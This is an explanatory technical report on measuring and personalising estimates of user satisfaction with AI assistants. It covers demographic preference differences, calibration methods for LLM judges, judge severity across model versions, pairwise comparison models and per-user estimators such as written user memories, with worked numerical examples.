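Some of the age difference may come from what people asked. The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that age was the most consistent predictor of how people use these models. The odds of using one for personal or emotional support were 26% lower for each additional ten years of age. In HUMAINE, participants chose their own topics, so a model that is good at the things young people ask about would rank higher among young people even if old people judged every reply the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people of different ages judge replies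 to the same requests.

Users' preferences also differ by language. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) split votes from LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single choice when they pooled all the votes, but it did noticeably worse in some languages. A mixture of four models had a higher win rate in the worst-served language group.

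### How quickly groups become too small

HUMAINE has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of its 22 demographic groups. Because 28 models form 378 possible pairs, each group has only about five to seven comparisons per pair. Combining two characteristics reduces the numbers further. Black supporters of Reform UK, a British party, made only 26 comparisons. For combinations of age, ethnicity and politics, the median was 105 comparisons, and 47% of the combinations had fewer than 100.

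If a model wins about half of its comparisons, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 2 percentage points with 2,000 comparisons, 10 points with 105 and 19 points with 26. A developer who searches hundreds of small groups for the least satisfied one will probably find a group whose ratings were low by chance. Partial pooling guards against this by pulling each group's estimated preferences toward the average, most strongly for the groups with the least data. As a result, it can also hide a small group whose real preferences are unusual.

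Petrova and colleagues also had to assume that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add together. When they checked this on tie rates, the rates for combinations of two characteristics differed from the sum by up to 2 percentage points in the US and 8.5 points in the UK. The UK figure comes from combining politics with ethnicity, where some groups are tiny. With 26 comparisons, a tie rate of about 11% has a standard error of 6 points, so a difference that large could be chance.

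If a language model is used to fill the gaps by answering as a member of a small group, it may exaggerate how much groups differ. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared such simulated people with real survey respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. These were opinions on social questions rather than ratings of assistants, but a simulation of ratings with the same flaw would show preference groups where hardly any exist.

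### Satisfaction or behaviour

When developers infer satisfaction from behaviour, two equally satisfied groups may receive different estimates because they behave differently. Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, using two weeks of logs from the search engine Bing, covering 4 million users. They looked at how often users rephrased a query, how many results users clicked, how many they stayed on for more than 30 seconds, and a combined estimate of satisfaction.

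All four measures suggested that older users were more satisfied, but the difference may have had other causes. Someone who reads slowly may stay on a useless page for 30 seconds, and the groups also searched for different things. Queries for a particular website, which are easy to answer, made up 30% of older users' searches and 13% of younger users'. The researchers tried three ways to adjust for such differences.

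The first analysis compared only near-identical searches, in which people of different ages typed the same query for a website, saw the same results and ended on the same page. This left 1.2 million of the original 32 million searches, and the differences in estimated satisfaction between age groups became much smaller. The second analysis used a larger sample and a statistical model that adjusts for the topic and difficulty of each query. Older users still appeared slightly more satisfied, especially on hard queries.

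The third method estimated differences in satisfaction directly, by comparing pairs of searches for the same query by people from different groups. It counted one person as more satisfied only if the two people's behaviour differed by much more than demographic habits could explain. The threshold was 2.5 times the largest demographic effect in the statistical model. The probability that the older person was more satisfied was only slightly above 0.5. None of the methods found a meaningful difference between men and women.

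Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that even the small age difference reflects satisfaction, because they saw the same pattern in data from a competing search engine. They think both results more likely come from a difference in behaviour that they hadn't modelled.

The near-identical searches are weaker evidence of equal service than they seem. The researchers kept a search only if the user ended on the page that most people wanted, which removes many of the searches that failed. They also kept only popular queries for websites, although the largest age differences in the statistical model were on hard queries. Matching on the query tests only whether the search engine does equally well for young and old people who search for the same thing. If young people ask harder questions and get worse answers, the matching hides that they are worse served overall.

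An estimator trained on rephrased requests or expressions of thanks will overstate a group's satisfaction if that group thanks the assistant out of habit. Comparing groups on similar requests doesn't remove this error, so developers also need some direct ratings from each group to check how its behaviour relates to satisfaction.

### Differences within a group

Even when two groups really differ, knowing someone's group may not predict that person's preferences well. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. In most cases, two of the replies expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and one was balanced. In every country, average choices clustered around the balanced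 replies, but substantial numbers of people leaned toward each of the opposing values. An estimator that used only a user's country would therefore miss much of the variation between people.

Two smaller results also suggest that demographics are often the wrong characteristic to use. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people tend to prefer replies that sound less human, with no significant differences by race, gender or age. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), age, gender and education did not significantly predict how people rated answers from language models and therapists, but their own experience of therapy did. A developer may learn more by asking users about experience relevant to the product than by asking their age. Non-significant results can come from small samples, so neither study rules out modest demographic differences.

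A group's preferences can stay hidden, however many people rate, if none of the replies they rate fits those preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but if every candidate reply is secular, the ratings can't show this difference. When the researchers sampled four replies from the same model, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, included a reply with traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values together raised this to 60%.

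## Adjusting scores to one person's scale

A developer who has some of Ben's own ratings can use them instead of guessing from his age or country how he will rate. The easiest way is to adjust the estimator's scores without changing the estimator itself. This can correct for differences in how people use the scale, but some of the methods also remove the evidence that an assistant has got worse.

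### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for two different things. Scale calibration adjusts predicted scores to match how a particular rater uses the scale. Probability calibration means that events predicted with probability p occur a fraction p of the time. Suppose an estimator gives every reply a 50% chance of satisfying the user, and Ana and Ben receive 100 replies each. If Ana likes 90 of hers and Ben likes 10 of his, the probabilities are calibrated for the two users together but off by 40 percentage points for each of them. A predicted score of 4 that fits Ben's scale also doesn't show how likely he is to give a 3.

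*LLM-Rubric* measured probability calibration separately from score accuracy. For each of the four possible ratings, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was below 0.05. The paper also uses "personalized calibration" for a network that weighs a language model's answers to nine questions differently for each annotator. This network is a personalised estimator because it can rank the same two conversations in opposite orders for two people.

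Scale calibration normally preserves order, so a reply with a higher raw score never ends up below one with a lower raw score. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on about 62,600 scores from four LLM judges. Fourteen of them significantly improved on the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Even the methods that could reorder replies didn't raise the correlation.

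This limit matters when a person's taste differs from the majority's. For example, an estimator might predict 4.6 for a detailed travel plan and 3.4 for a short one, while a user who prefers short plans rates the detailed one 3 and the short one 5. The best order-preserving adjustment gives both plans a 4. This reduces the error from 1.6 points to 1, but the developer still can't use the estimates to decide which plan to offer.

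Scale calibration can also raise the pooled correlation without making an estimator better at judging replies. In the earlier example with three replies, adding a point to the response model's predictions for Ana and subtracting one for Ben raises the pooled correlation from 0.63 to 1.00, while the within-user correlation stays at 1.00.

### Offsets and fitted curves

The simplest adjustment adds one number, an offset, to every prediction for a person. The developer estimates it from replies that have both a prediction and a rating from that person:

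offset = n / (n + k) · average of (rating − prediction)

Here n is the number of ratings the person has given, and k is the variance of the error in single ratings divided by the variance of severity across raters. The fraction n / (n + k) shrinks the offset towards zero when a person has given few ratings, because one low rating may be due to chance. Suppose k is 4 and Ben always rates two points below the prediction. His offset is −0.4 after one rating, −1 after four and −1.8 after 36. A new user has an offset of zero and gets the unadjusted prediction.

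Like the rater term in the crossed model, the offset can mistake bad service for strictness.

An offset moves all of a person's predictions equally, so it can't correct for someone who uses only part of the scale. Isotonic regression can, because it fits a curve to each rater:

f = the non-decreasing function that minimises Σ (yᵢ − f(sᵢ))²

Here sᵢ is the raw score of reply i and yᵢ is the person's rating of it. The usual algorithm averages the ratings at each raw score and merges neighbouring averages that are in the wrong order. Suppose Ben rates equally many replies at raw scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and his ratings average 2, 3.5, 3 and 4. The two middle averages are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their mean, 3.25. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how the same algorithm can calibrate predicted probabilities.

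The fitted curve exactly preserves the average of the person's ratings, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out. But it gives Ben the same adjusted score for a raw 3 and a raw 4. With few ratings, many such merges will be due to chance, so isotonic regression needs more data from each person than an offset does.

Isotonic regression can also compress scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted a separate curve to each of three LLM judges that had scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. The curves removed the average gap but squeezed the scores together, because they raised all of them while the maximum stayed at 5.

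Getting the average right doesn't make individual predictions accurate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges' scores with workers' ratings and used isotonic regression to remove the judges' average error. Even in the ten best conditions, the adjusted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. At best, using them would reduce the typical error from 1.94 points, the standard deviation of the ratings, to about 1.86.

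### Matching a person's past ratings

Wang and colleagues use two methods that need only a person's past ratings and a batch of new raw scores. In their tests, each batch contained an average of about 18 turns from one user on one kind of task.

Mean-shift calibration moves the whole batch so that its average matches the person's past average:

adjusted score = raw score + mean of past ratings − mean of raw scores in the batch

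It then rounds the result to a whole number and keeps it between 1 and 5.

CDF calibration takes its name from the cumulative distribution function F, which gives the share of past ratings at or below each score. It ranks the new replies by raw score and gives each one the past rating at the same relative position:

adjusted score = F⁻¹((rank + 0.5) / m)

Ranks start at 0 for the lowest reply, and m is the number of replies in the batch. F⁻¹(p) is the lowest score with at least a fraction p of the past ratings at or below it.

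Suppose Clara's past ratings are one 3, six 4s and three 5s, and the estimator gives four new replies raw scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Her past ratings average 4.2 and the raw scores average 3, so mean shift adds 1.2 to each raw score. CDF calibration uses the share of her past ratings at or below each value, which is 10% for 3, 70% for 4 and 100% for 5.

| Raw score | After adding 1.2 | Mean-shift score | Position in the batch | CDF score |
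|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 3 | 12.5% | 4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4 | 37.5% | 4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4 | 62.5% | 4 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5 | 87.5% | 5 |

Mean shift classifies the worst reply as dissatisfying, but CDF calibration can't. The lowest position in a batch of four is 12.5%, and only 10% of Clara's past ratings are 3s, so CDF calibration has to score the reply above 3.

Suppose the assistant gets worse and every raw score drops by one, to 1, 2, 2 and 3. The batch average falls to 2, so mean shift adds 2.2 instead of 1.2 and returns 3, 4, 4 and 5 again. The ranks haven't changed, so CDF calibration returns 4, 4, 4 and 5 again. The adjusted scores don't show the decline, and they wouldn't show an equal improvement either.

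The problem is even clearer in smaller batches. If Clara's batch contains a single reply, both methods give it a 4, whatever its raw score. In a batch of ten, CDF calibration gives a 3 to the reply with the lowest raw score even if all ten are excellent.

Both methods therefore assume that the new replies satisfy the person about as well, on average, as the ones that person rated before. Wang and colleagues state only that past ratings provide a useful reference scale for future ones, and they expect this to hold best within the same kind of task, but their tests took each user's past ratings from other kinds of task. If Clara is easy to please about recipes and hard to please about travel, using her recipe ratings as the scale will overestimate her satisfaction with travel plans.

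The assumption is reasonable for finding a user's worst turns in old logs, if the assistant and the tasks stayed much the same. It is not suitable for comparing two versions of an assistant, because it means assuming they are equally good.

Reproducing the full spread of a person's ratings has another cost. If predictions have the same mean and standard deviation (SD) as the ratings and correlate with them at r, then

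RMSE = SD · √(2(1 − r))

Always predicting the person's average gives an RMSE equal to the SD of their ratings. Matching the spread therefore gives larger errors than a constant guess when r is below 0.5, and most correlations reported so far between LLM judges and users' own ratings are well below 0.5. A developer may still accept the larger errors, because a constant guess of 4 never flags a dissatisfied turn.

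### Scoring against a fixed reference

When Wang and colleagues compare assistants, they use a reference that doesn't depend on the new replies. It is a set of conversations for which they have both the user's ratings and the estimator's raw scores. They find the position of a new raw score among the old raw scores, then take the rating at the same position:

adjusted score = F_ratings⁻¹(F_raw(raw score))

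Subasic and colleagues use the same formula to fit an LLM judge to a group of human raters.

Suppose the estimator had scored each of Clara's ten past replies one point below her rating. The formula then turns a raw 2 into a 3, a raw 3 into a 4 and a raw 4 into a 5.

| | Raw scores | Adjusted scores | Average | Dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant got worse | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4.00 | 1 |
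| After | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.25 | 3 |

The decline is now visible but looks slightly too small, because Clara has never given a score below 3 and the formula can only return scores she has used. A reply far worse than anything in the reference set would still get a 3.

Tied raw scores can cause an error in the other direction. If the estimator had given all ten past replies a 4, a new reply with a raw 4 would be at position 100% and receive a 5, although Clara's average is 4.2. Using the middle of the tied group (position 50%) instead would give the reply a 4.

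In Wang and colleagues' comparison, each assistant wrote new replies for the same 300 turns in old conversations. The turns came from 180 combinations of user and task, an average of fewer than two per combination. Calibrating within such small batches would have given every assistant nearly the same score. With the fixed reference, average predicted satisfaction ranged from 4.43 for minimax-m2.7 to 4.81 for kimi-k2.6.

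A fixed reference works only if the relation between raw scores and ratings stays the same. The method fails if Clara's expectations rise and she starts giving lower ratings. It also fails if the developer replaces the language model inside the estimator with a stricter one, because the raw scores then fall and the adjusted scores show a drop in satisfaction that never happened.

### How strict the estimator is

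An LLM judge, like a human rater, has its own severity. In the audit *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), twelve LLM judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points.

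Correlations with the human scores did not reveal this. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, with the most lenient at 0.50 and the strictest at 0.53. On four sets of English essays, the judges' average scores spread over 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

In all five cases that Sunkavalli tested, replacing a model with a newer version also changed how severely it scored. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, so a school that switched would have seen its students' writing appear to decline by 0.74 standard deviations. Correcting each version with 100 essays that people had already scored removed this false decline on average, with an error of up to 13 points in 95% of cases.

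Checking for such a change takes fewer essays. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Newer models have since replaced those in the audit and may differ in severity, so the check is worth repeating with every update.

Sunkavalli also used essays with human scores to compare ways of correcting the judges.

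| Correction | Average RMSE in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset from 10 essays | 167 |
| Offset from 100 essays | 160 |
| Straight line fitted to 100 essays | 154 |
| Full distribution matched on 100 essays | 178 |

Sunkavalli attributes the last method's poor result to overfitting, but the formula for matched spreads offers a simpler explanation. The paper's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation was 0.52. With those values, matching the full distribution should give an RMSE of about 177 even with unlimited data. An ordinary regression line should give 154, which is the figure observed for the straight line. Even that error is large, since always guessing the average human score would give about 180.

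A judge's severity matters most when scores are compared with a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed according to the human scores but failed according to one strict judge, Amazon's Nova Lite. Adding an offset to its scores reduced these wrong fails to 10% of all essays but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. The share of dissatisfied turns also depends on a cut-off, so a strict judge can greatly overstate it.

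Sachdeva and Boudol, also in August 2026, placed LLM raters on a scale set by people. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model to human ratings of hate speech and held the resulting values for comments and questions fixed. They then estimated the severity of nine language models and new thresholds between scores. All nine were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they gave high hatefulness ratings more readily.

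A single severity value doesn't fully describe how these models rate. They gave high ratings even more readily than their overall severity predicted when asked whether a comment was hate speech, but generally less readily when asked about violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly more severe. An offset estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

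Neither study concerns conversations, so the size and direction of the judges' severity may not carry over to them. Most of the essay judges scored lower than people did, while the hate-speech raters scored higher. Correlation missed these differences because it is unaffected by a constant shift, which is true for any kind of rating. The same remedy also applies to conversations, which is to have the judge score a fixed set of examples that people have already rated.

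Züfle and colleagues applied this remedy to conversations. They chose 32 of their recorded conversations between strangers and adjusted each judge's scores to the mean and standard deviation of the participants' own:

adjusted score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) · (raw score − judge mean)

They then tried the adjustment on 200 phone-style conversations about booking or changing a flight, most of them with an AI agent. The average distance between the judges' distributions of overall scores fell by 80%. But most judges picked the more successful of two calls no more often than a rule that always chose the shorter one, which was right 65% of the time. Human raters agreed with each other's majority choice 84% of the time. People had only compared these calls in pairs, so the test doesn't show whether the adjusted scores would match human scores.

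Ben's offset corrects for his severity and the judge's severity together. If a new judge model is one point stricter, every user's offset becomes wrong by one point. A developer can avoid re-estimating them all by keeping a shared offset for the judge and a separate one for each user. After an update, the developer only needs to rescore a stored set of conversations to correct the shared offset.

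### Comparing instead of rating

Another way to deal with severity is to ask which of two conversations was better. Suppose each rating is the quality q of the reply plus a constant b for the rater, negative if the rater is strict. When Ana rates replies 1 and 2, her constant cancels:

(q₁ + b_Ana) − (q₂ + b_Ana) = q₁ − q₂

When Ana rates reply 1 and Ben rates reply 2, the difference in severity remains:

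(q₁ + b_Ana) − (q₂ + b_Ben) = q₁ − q₂ + (b_Ana − b_Ben)

In the earlier example, Ana rates three replies 3, 4 and 5, and Ben rates the same replies 1, 2 and 3. Both think the third is best and the first is worst, so comparing two ratings from the same person always gives the right order. There are six ways to compare Ana's rating of one reply with Ben's rating of another. Three give the right order, two give the wrong order and one gives a tie. Turning ratings into comparisons therefore removes differences in severity only if the same person rated both items.

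Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, trained a model called CMADE to predict which of two dialogues gave the user a better experience. They used 3,608 conversations about films between Alexa users and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. At the end, each user rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to Gunrock again, and 44% gave a 5. An expert read 50 of the dialogues that users had rated 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

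Two experts also compared about 400 pairs of dialogues and agreed well with each other (kappa 0.83). Their choices contradicted the users' ratings in 45% of the pairs where the ratings differed by one point, and in 16% of the pairs where they differed by four points.

CMADE gives each dialogue a score o and turns the difference into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(o_A − o_B))

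Liang and colleagues train it in three stages, which also clean the ratings:

1. They replace one message in a dialogue with a random message from another dialogue and train BERT to tell the original from the altered copy. This teaches the model how a normal conversation flows without using any ratings.
2. They replace each dialogue's rating with the average rating of the 50 most similar dialogues. They then train the model on random pairs of dialogues, labelled by which has the higher average.
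3. They estimate how much each user's original rating helps or hurts predictions of the experts' choices on 200 pairs. They use the Shapley value, the average change in performance when that rating joins every possible subset of the others. They remove the harmful ratings and train the model again on random pairs of those that remain.

On 203 other pairs, CMADE agreed with the experts 89.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a BERT model trained to predict the users' ratings directly and 73.0% for one trained on pairs without the cleaning steps. The margin of error for CMADE on 203 pairs is about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is too large to be chance.

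The training pairs, however, come from random dialogues, so most pairs compare ratings from different users. Ana's 4 for a mediocre conversation still ranks above Ben's 3 for a good one. Differences in severity cancel out only in the test pairs, where the same expert read both dialogues. Cleaning reduces their effect in training, because averaging over 50 dialogues mixes strict and lenient users, and the last stage drops ratings that conflict with the experts' choices.

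The 89.2% also measures agreement with experts, not with the people who had the conversations. The last stage marked one rating of 5 as noise, for a dialogue in which the chatbot failed to recognise Harry Potter and the user ended with "stop i gotta go". That 5 was probably a mistake, but the same procedure would discard an honest 5 from a user who enjoyed something the experts disliked.

*PAIRSAT* (2025) uses comparisons in which severity does cancel. Its preference data come from users who choose between two replies offered in the same conversation, so the same person judges both, with the same request and much the same expectations. Mokryn (2025), whose lab developed the model, explains that satisfaction labels are expensive and often specific to one domain, while such choices are abundant. PairSAT learns from both. A simple version of its training objective is

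loss = Σ (predicted satisfaction − label)² + λ · Σ log(1 + e^−(s_chosen − s_rejected))

The first sum covers conversations with satisfaction labels, and the second covers pairs of replies. Here s is the predicted satisfaction with a reply, and λ sets how much weight the pairs get. The second sum falls when the model scores the chosen reply above the rejected one. PairSAT outperformed models trained on satisfaction labels alone.

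The labels remain necessary because a choice between two replies doesn't show whether either was good enough. If Ben picks the less confusing of two bad travel plans, his choice is recorded the same way as a choice between two excellent ones. The model has to learn where satisfaction begins from the labels, so it also learns how severe the raters were. Severity doesn't affect the choices, but a model that pools them without data on who made them still favours the majority's taste.

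## Estimators fitted to particular people

Scale calibration keeps replies in the same order, so if most people prefer detailed travel plans, only a personalised estimator can rank a short one first for Ben. Some of these estimators give each person their own numerical weights. Others give a language model a summary of the person's past ratings, or place the person among preference patterns learned from many users. All of them can score better in tests by learning only how high someone tends to rate, so evaluators need to check whether they also learned what that person likes.

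### Nine questions and a small network

The method in *LLM-Rubric* predicts how satisfied a particular judge will be with a conversation about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It has three steps.

1. GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and answers nine multiple-choice questions, each in a separate prompt. Eight concern naturalness, sources and citations, redundancy, conciseness and the number of turns. The ninth asks for overall satisfaction from 1 to 4.
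2. The method records how probable GPT-3.5 considers each answer, for instance 60% for a 3 and 30% for a 4. These probabilities form a list of numbers, x.
3. A small neural network turns x into the probability of each rating from judge j.

Leaving out constant terms, the network computes

h₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ʲ) · x)

h₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ʲ) · h₁)

P(rating = k) = softmax((V + Vʲ) · h₂)

The function σ squashes each number into a fixed range, and softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities. All judges share the weights W₁, W₂ and V, while the weights marked j are specific to one judge. If a judge's own weights are all zero, the network makes the same prediction as for an average judge. The predicted rating is the mean of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for ratings of 1 to 4 give a prediction of 2.9.

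For training, a language model wrote 250 conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Three of 24 professional annotators rated each conversation, which gave 741 usable ratings, or about 31 per annotator. For the test, 13 of these annotators talked to the assistants themselves and rated their own conversations, 223 in total. The network therefore had to predict people's ratings as users from the ratings they had given as outside annotators.

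The estimator's error (RMSE) was 0.42 with personal weights and 0.60 without them, compared with 0.82 for always guessing the average training rating and 0.90 for GPT-3.5's direct answer to the satisfaction question. GPT-3.5 is old, and a current model would probably answer all nine questions more accurately. The questions are also suited to this kind of assistant. Removing the one about how many claims have citations lowered the correlation with the judges' ratings from 0.35 to 0.08, so an estimator for travel plans would need a different list.

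### An error and a correlation that don't fit together

The reported error and correlation contradict each other. Any set of predictions with a pooled correlation of r has an error of at least

SD · √(1 − r²)

where SD is the standard deviation of the actual ratings. This is the error that remains after the best possible straight-line rescaling of the predictions, so the predictions themselves can't do better. Guessing the average gives an error of 0.82, so the SD is at most about 0.82.

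| Estimator, tested on the judges' own conversations | Reported error | Reported correlation | Lowest error possible with that correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's direct answer | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Direct answer, fitted to each judge | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Nine questions, shared weights only | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Nine questions, personal weights | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

The second row misses its limit by only 0.02. The averages and spreads published for each assistant imply an SD closer to 0.80, which removes that gap. The last two rows miss their limits by too much for this change in SD to close the gaps.

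The paper describes the correlation as a test of whether the predictions can rank pairs of conversation and judge, which means it pools all the judges. The figures for the personal weights would make sense if the correlation were instead calculated separately for each judge. The network could then have a small error because it predicted scores close to each judge's usual one, even if it was poor at telling a judge's good conversations from the bad ones.

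A within-judge correlation wouldn't explain the row with shared weights either. That network isn't told who is rating, so its error should include all the differences in severity between judges, and its minimum error would still be about 0.80. The judges' own conversations may have revealed who was writing, but the training conversations can't have, because the researchers assigned them to judges at random. The same contradiction appears there. An estimator given only other judges' answers to the questions had an error of 0.49 and a correlation of 0.36, but that correlation requires an error of at least 0.76.

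So either the errors or the correlations are wrong. If the errors are right, the correlation with personal weights must be at least 0.86, which is higher than the 0.72 that the same network reached when given the judge's own answers to the other eight questions. The correlation of 0.35 is more believable, and close to what other studies find for users' own ratings. If it is right, the method explains at most 12% of the variance in ratings, not the three quarters that the paper derives from the error. Recomputing both figures from the researchers' published code and data could show which is wrong. Personal weights did better than shared ones on both measures, which makes that comparison more trustworthy than either figure alone.

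### Scale use or different priorities

Personal weights can capture both how a judge uses the rating scale and how much the judge cares about citations or brevity. The tests that used the judges' own answers to the eight narrower questions help separate the two. They compared a version of the network with only shared weights, a version that added an isotonic curve for each judge, and the full version with personal weights. An isotonic curve adjusts the scale but can't reverse the order of two conversations.

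| Given the judge's own eight answers | Correlation, training conversations | Correlation, judges' own conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Shared weights and a curve for each judge | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Personal weights | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The curves recover a third of the gain from personal weights on the training conversations and half of it on the judges' own conversations. The rest presumably comes from differences in how judges weigh the criteria. By the reported errors, the curves recover about 80–90% of the gain, but those errors look wrong.

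This split probably understates the role of scale use. A strict judge also gives low answers to the eight narrower questions, so even the version with shared weights gets some information about how strict the judge is. When the network's input was other judges' answers instead, adding a curve for each judge raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.48.

### A written memory of each user

Wang and colleagues fit their estimator to each user without training a network. A language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the user's profile and rated conversations, with the turns grouped by score. It then writes a "memory" that describes what separated this user's 3s from their 4s and their 4s from their 5s. The researchers instruct the model to leave out descriptions that would fit everyone. The memory also records the user's average score, specific requirements and preferred format.

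For a user like Clara, the memory might state that a plan earns a 4 if it keeps to her budget and a 5 if it also lists prices. The model first decides whether a new reply meets her standard for a 4. If not, it chooses among 1, 2 and 3. If so, it checks the reply against her standard for a 5. CDF calibration then matches the scores to the distribution of her past ratings.

The test covered 6,474 turns from 90 users. To predict a user's ratings for one kind of task, such as travel planning, the estimator could use only that user's ratings from other kinds of task, an average of roughly 54 rated turns.

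| Estimator | Pooled correlation | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Generic judge with the highest correlation | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Judge shown similar past turns and their ratings | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| User's rating of the most similar past turn, copied | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| User memory with calibration | 0.36 | 0.37 |

About 16% of the ratings in the full dataset are 3 or lower, so flagging every turn as dissatisfied would give an F1 of about 0.27. Of the four estimators, only the one with the memory clearly beats that score. Showing the judge the raw past turns worked much worse than giving it the summary, although only the estimator with the memory also had calibration.

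A smaller test with 20 users and 1,594 turns measured what each part contributes.

| Judge model | Information about the user | Pooled correlation | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | Memory | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Memory and CDF calibration | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Memory | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Memory and CDF calibration | 0.42 | 0.42 |

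The memory makes the largest difference, but the table doesn't include a judge with calibration but no memory. Without the memory, Qwen3-8B found almost none of the dissatisfied turns, probably because it rarely gave a 3 or lower. Calibration alone would have forced it to give some low scores. A judge with another user's memory would also have been a useful comparison, since any memory might make the model stricter.

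The memory can also mislead the judge. In one case, a user asked for an anniversary gift, and the judge criticised the reply for ignoring requirements about travel and language learning that came from the memory of other tasks.

### How much of the correlation is skill

The memory contains the user's average score, and calibration also uses the user's past ratings, so some of the correlation of 0.36 must come from differences in how high users usually rate. Wang and colleagues define a within-user measure in their appendix and describe a baseline that predicts each user's past average, but they report no results for either.

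A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let B be the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between users' averages. A model that always predicts the user's average has a pooled correlation of √B. If an estimator's scores have the same average and spread as each user's ratings, which is what CDF calibration aims for, then

pooled correlation = B + (1 − B) · within-user correlation

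| B | Pooled correlation of the user's average | Within-user correlation implied by 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 13% | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.09 |

If B is above 13%, guessing each user's average rating would achieve a higher pooled correlation than the estimator. The result for copied ratings suggests that B could be that large. A rating copied from a different kind of task contains little information about the new reply. If it reflects only how the user rates in general, the same formula gives a B of about 33% and a within-user correlation of about 0.05 for the estimator. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because similar requests may get replies with similar faults, but they show that skill might account for little of the 0.36 pooled correlation.

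The F1 scores are more encouraging. Calibration largely fixes how many of a user's turns the estimator flags, so the judge mainly determines which ones. Copied ratings should flag about as many turns per user but depend less on the reply, and their F1 score is 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the memory. The estimator therefore seems somewhat able to find a user's bad turns, even if it is poor at telling a 4 from a 5. Wang and colleagues have released their data and code, so anyone can compute the missing within-user figures.

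### Ranking assistants with the estimator

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, PersTurnBench, compares assistants by their new replies to 300 old turns. The estimator with the memory scores these replies using the fixed reference. An assistant's scores are averaged for each user, and those averages are then averaged over the 90 users.

| Assistant | Predicted satisfaction | 95% interval | Predicted dissatisfied turns |
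|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k2.6 | 4.81 | 4.74–4.88 | 1.3% |
| glm-5.1 | 4.80 | 4.72–4.87 | 2.7% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 4.79 | 4.72–4.86 | 2.7% |
| gpt-5.5 | 4.69 | 4.60–4.78 | 5.7% |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 4.64 | 4.54–4.73 | 4.7% |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 4.63 | 4.51–4.74 | 6.0% |
| minimax-m2.7 | 4.43 | 4.30–4.54 | 13.7% |

Such averages can still be useful when the correlation on single turns is weak. If the estimator's errors were random, an error of one point per turn would shrink to about 0.06 in an average over 300 turns. But an estimator that scores a certain style too high makes the same error on every reply in that style, and averaging doesn't remove it. The intervals in the table cover uncertainty from the choice of users and turns, but not this kind of error.

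Knowing each user's average rating doesn't help rank the assistants either, because every assistant answers the same users. The ranking depends on how well the estimator distinguishes better replies from worse ones for the same person, which Wang and colleagues didn't report. They tested the estimator only on the replies in the original conversations, and no user rated the new replies.

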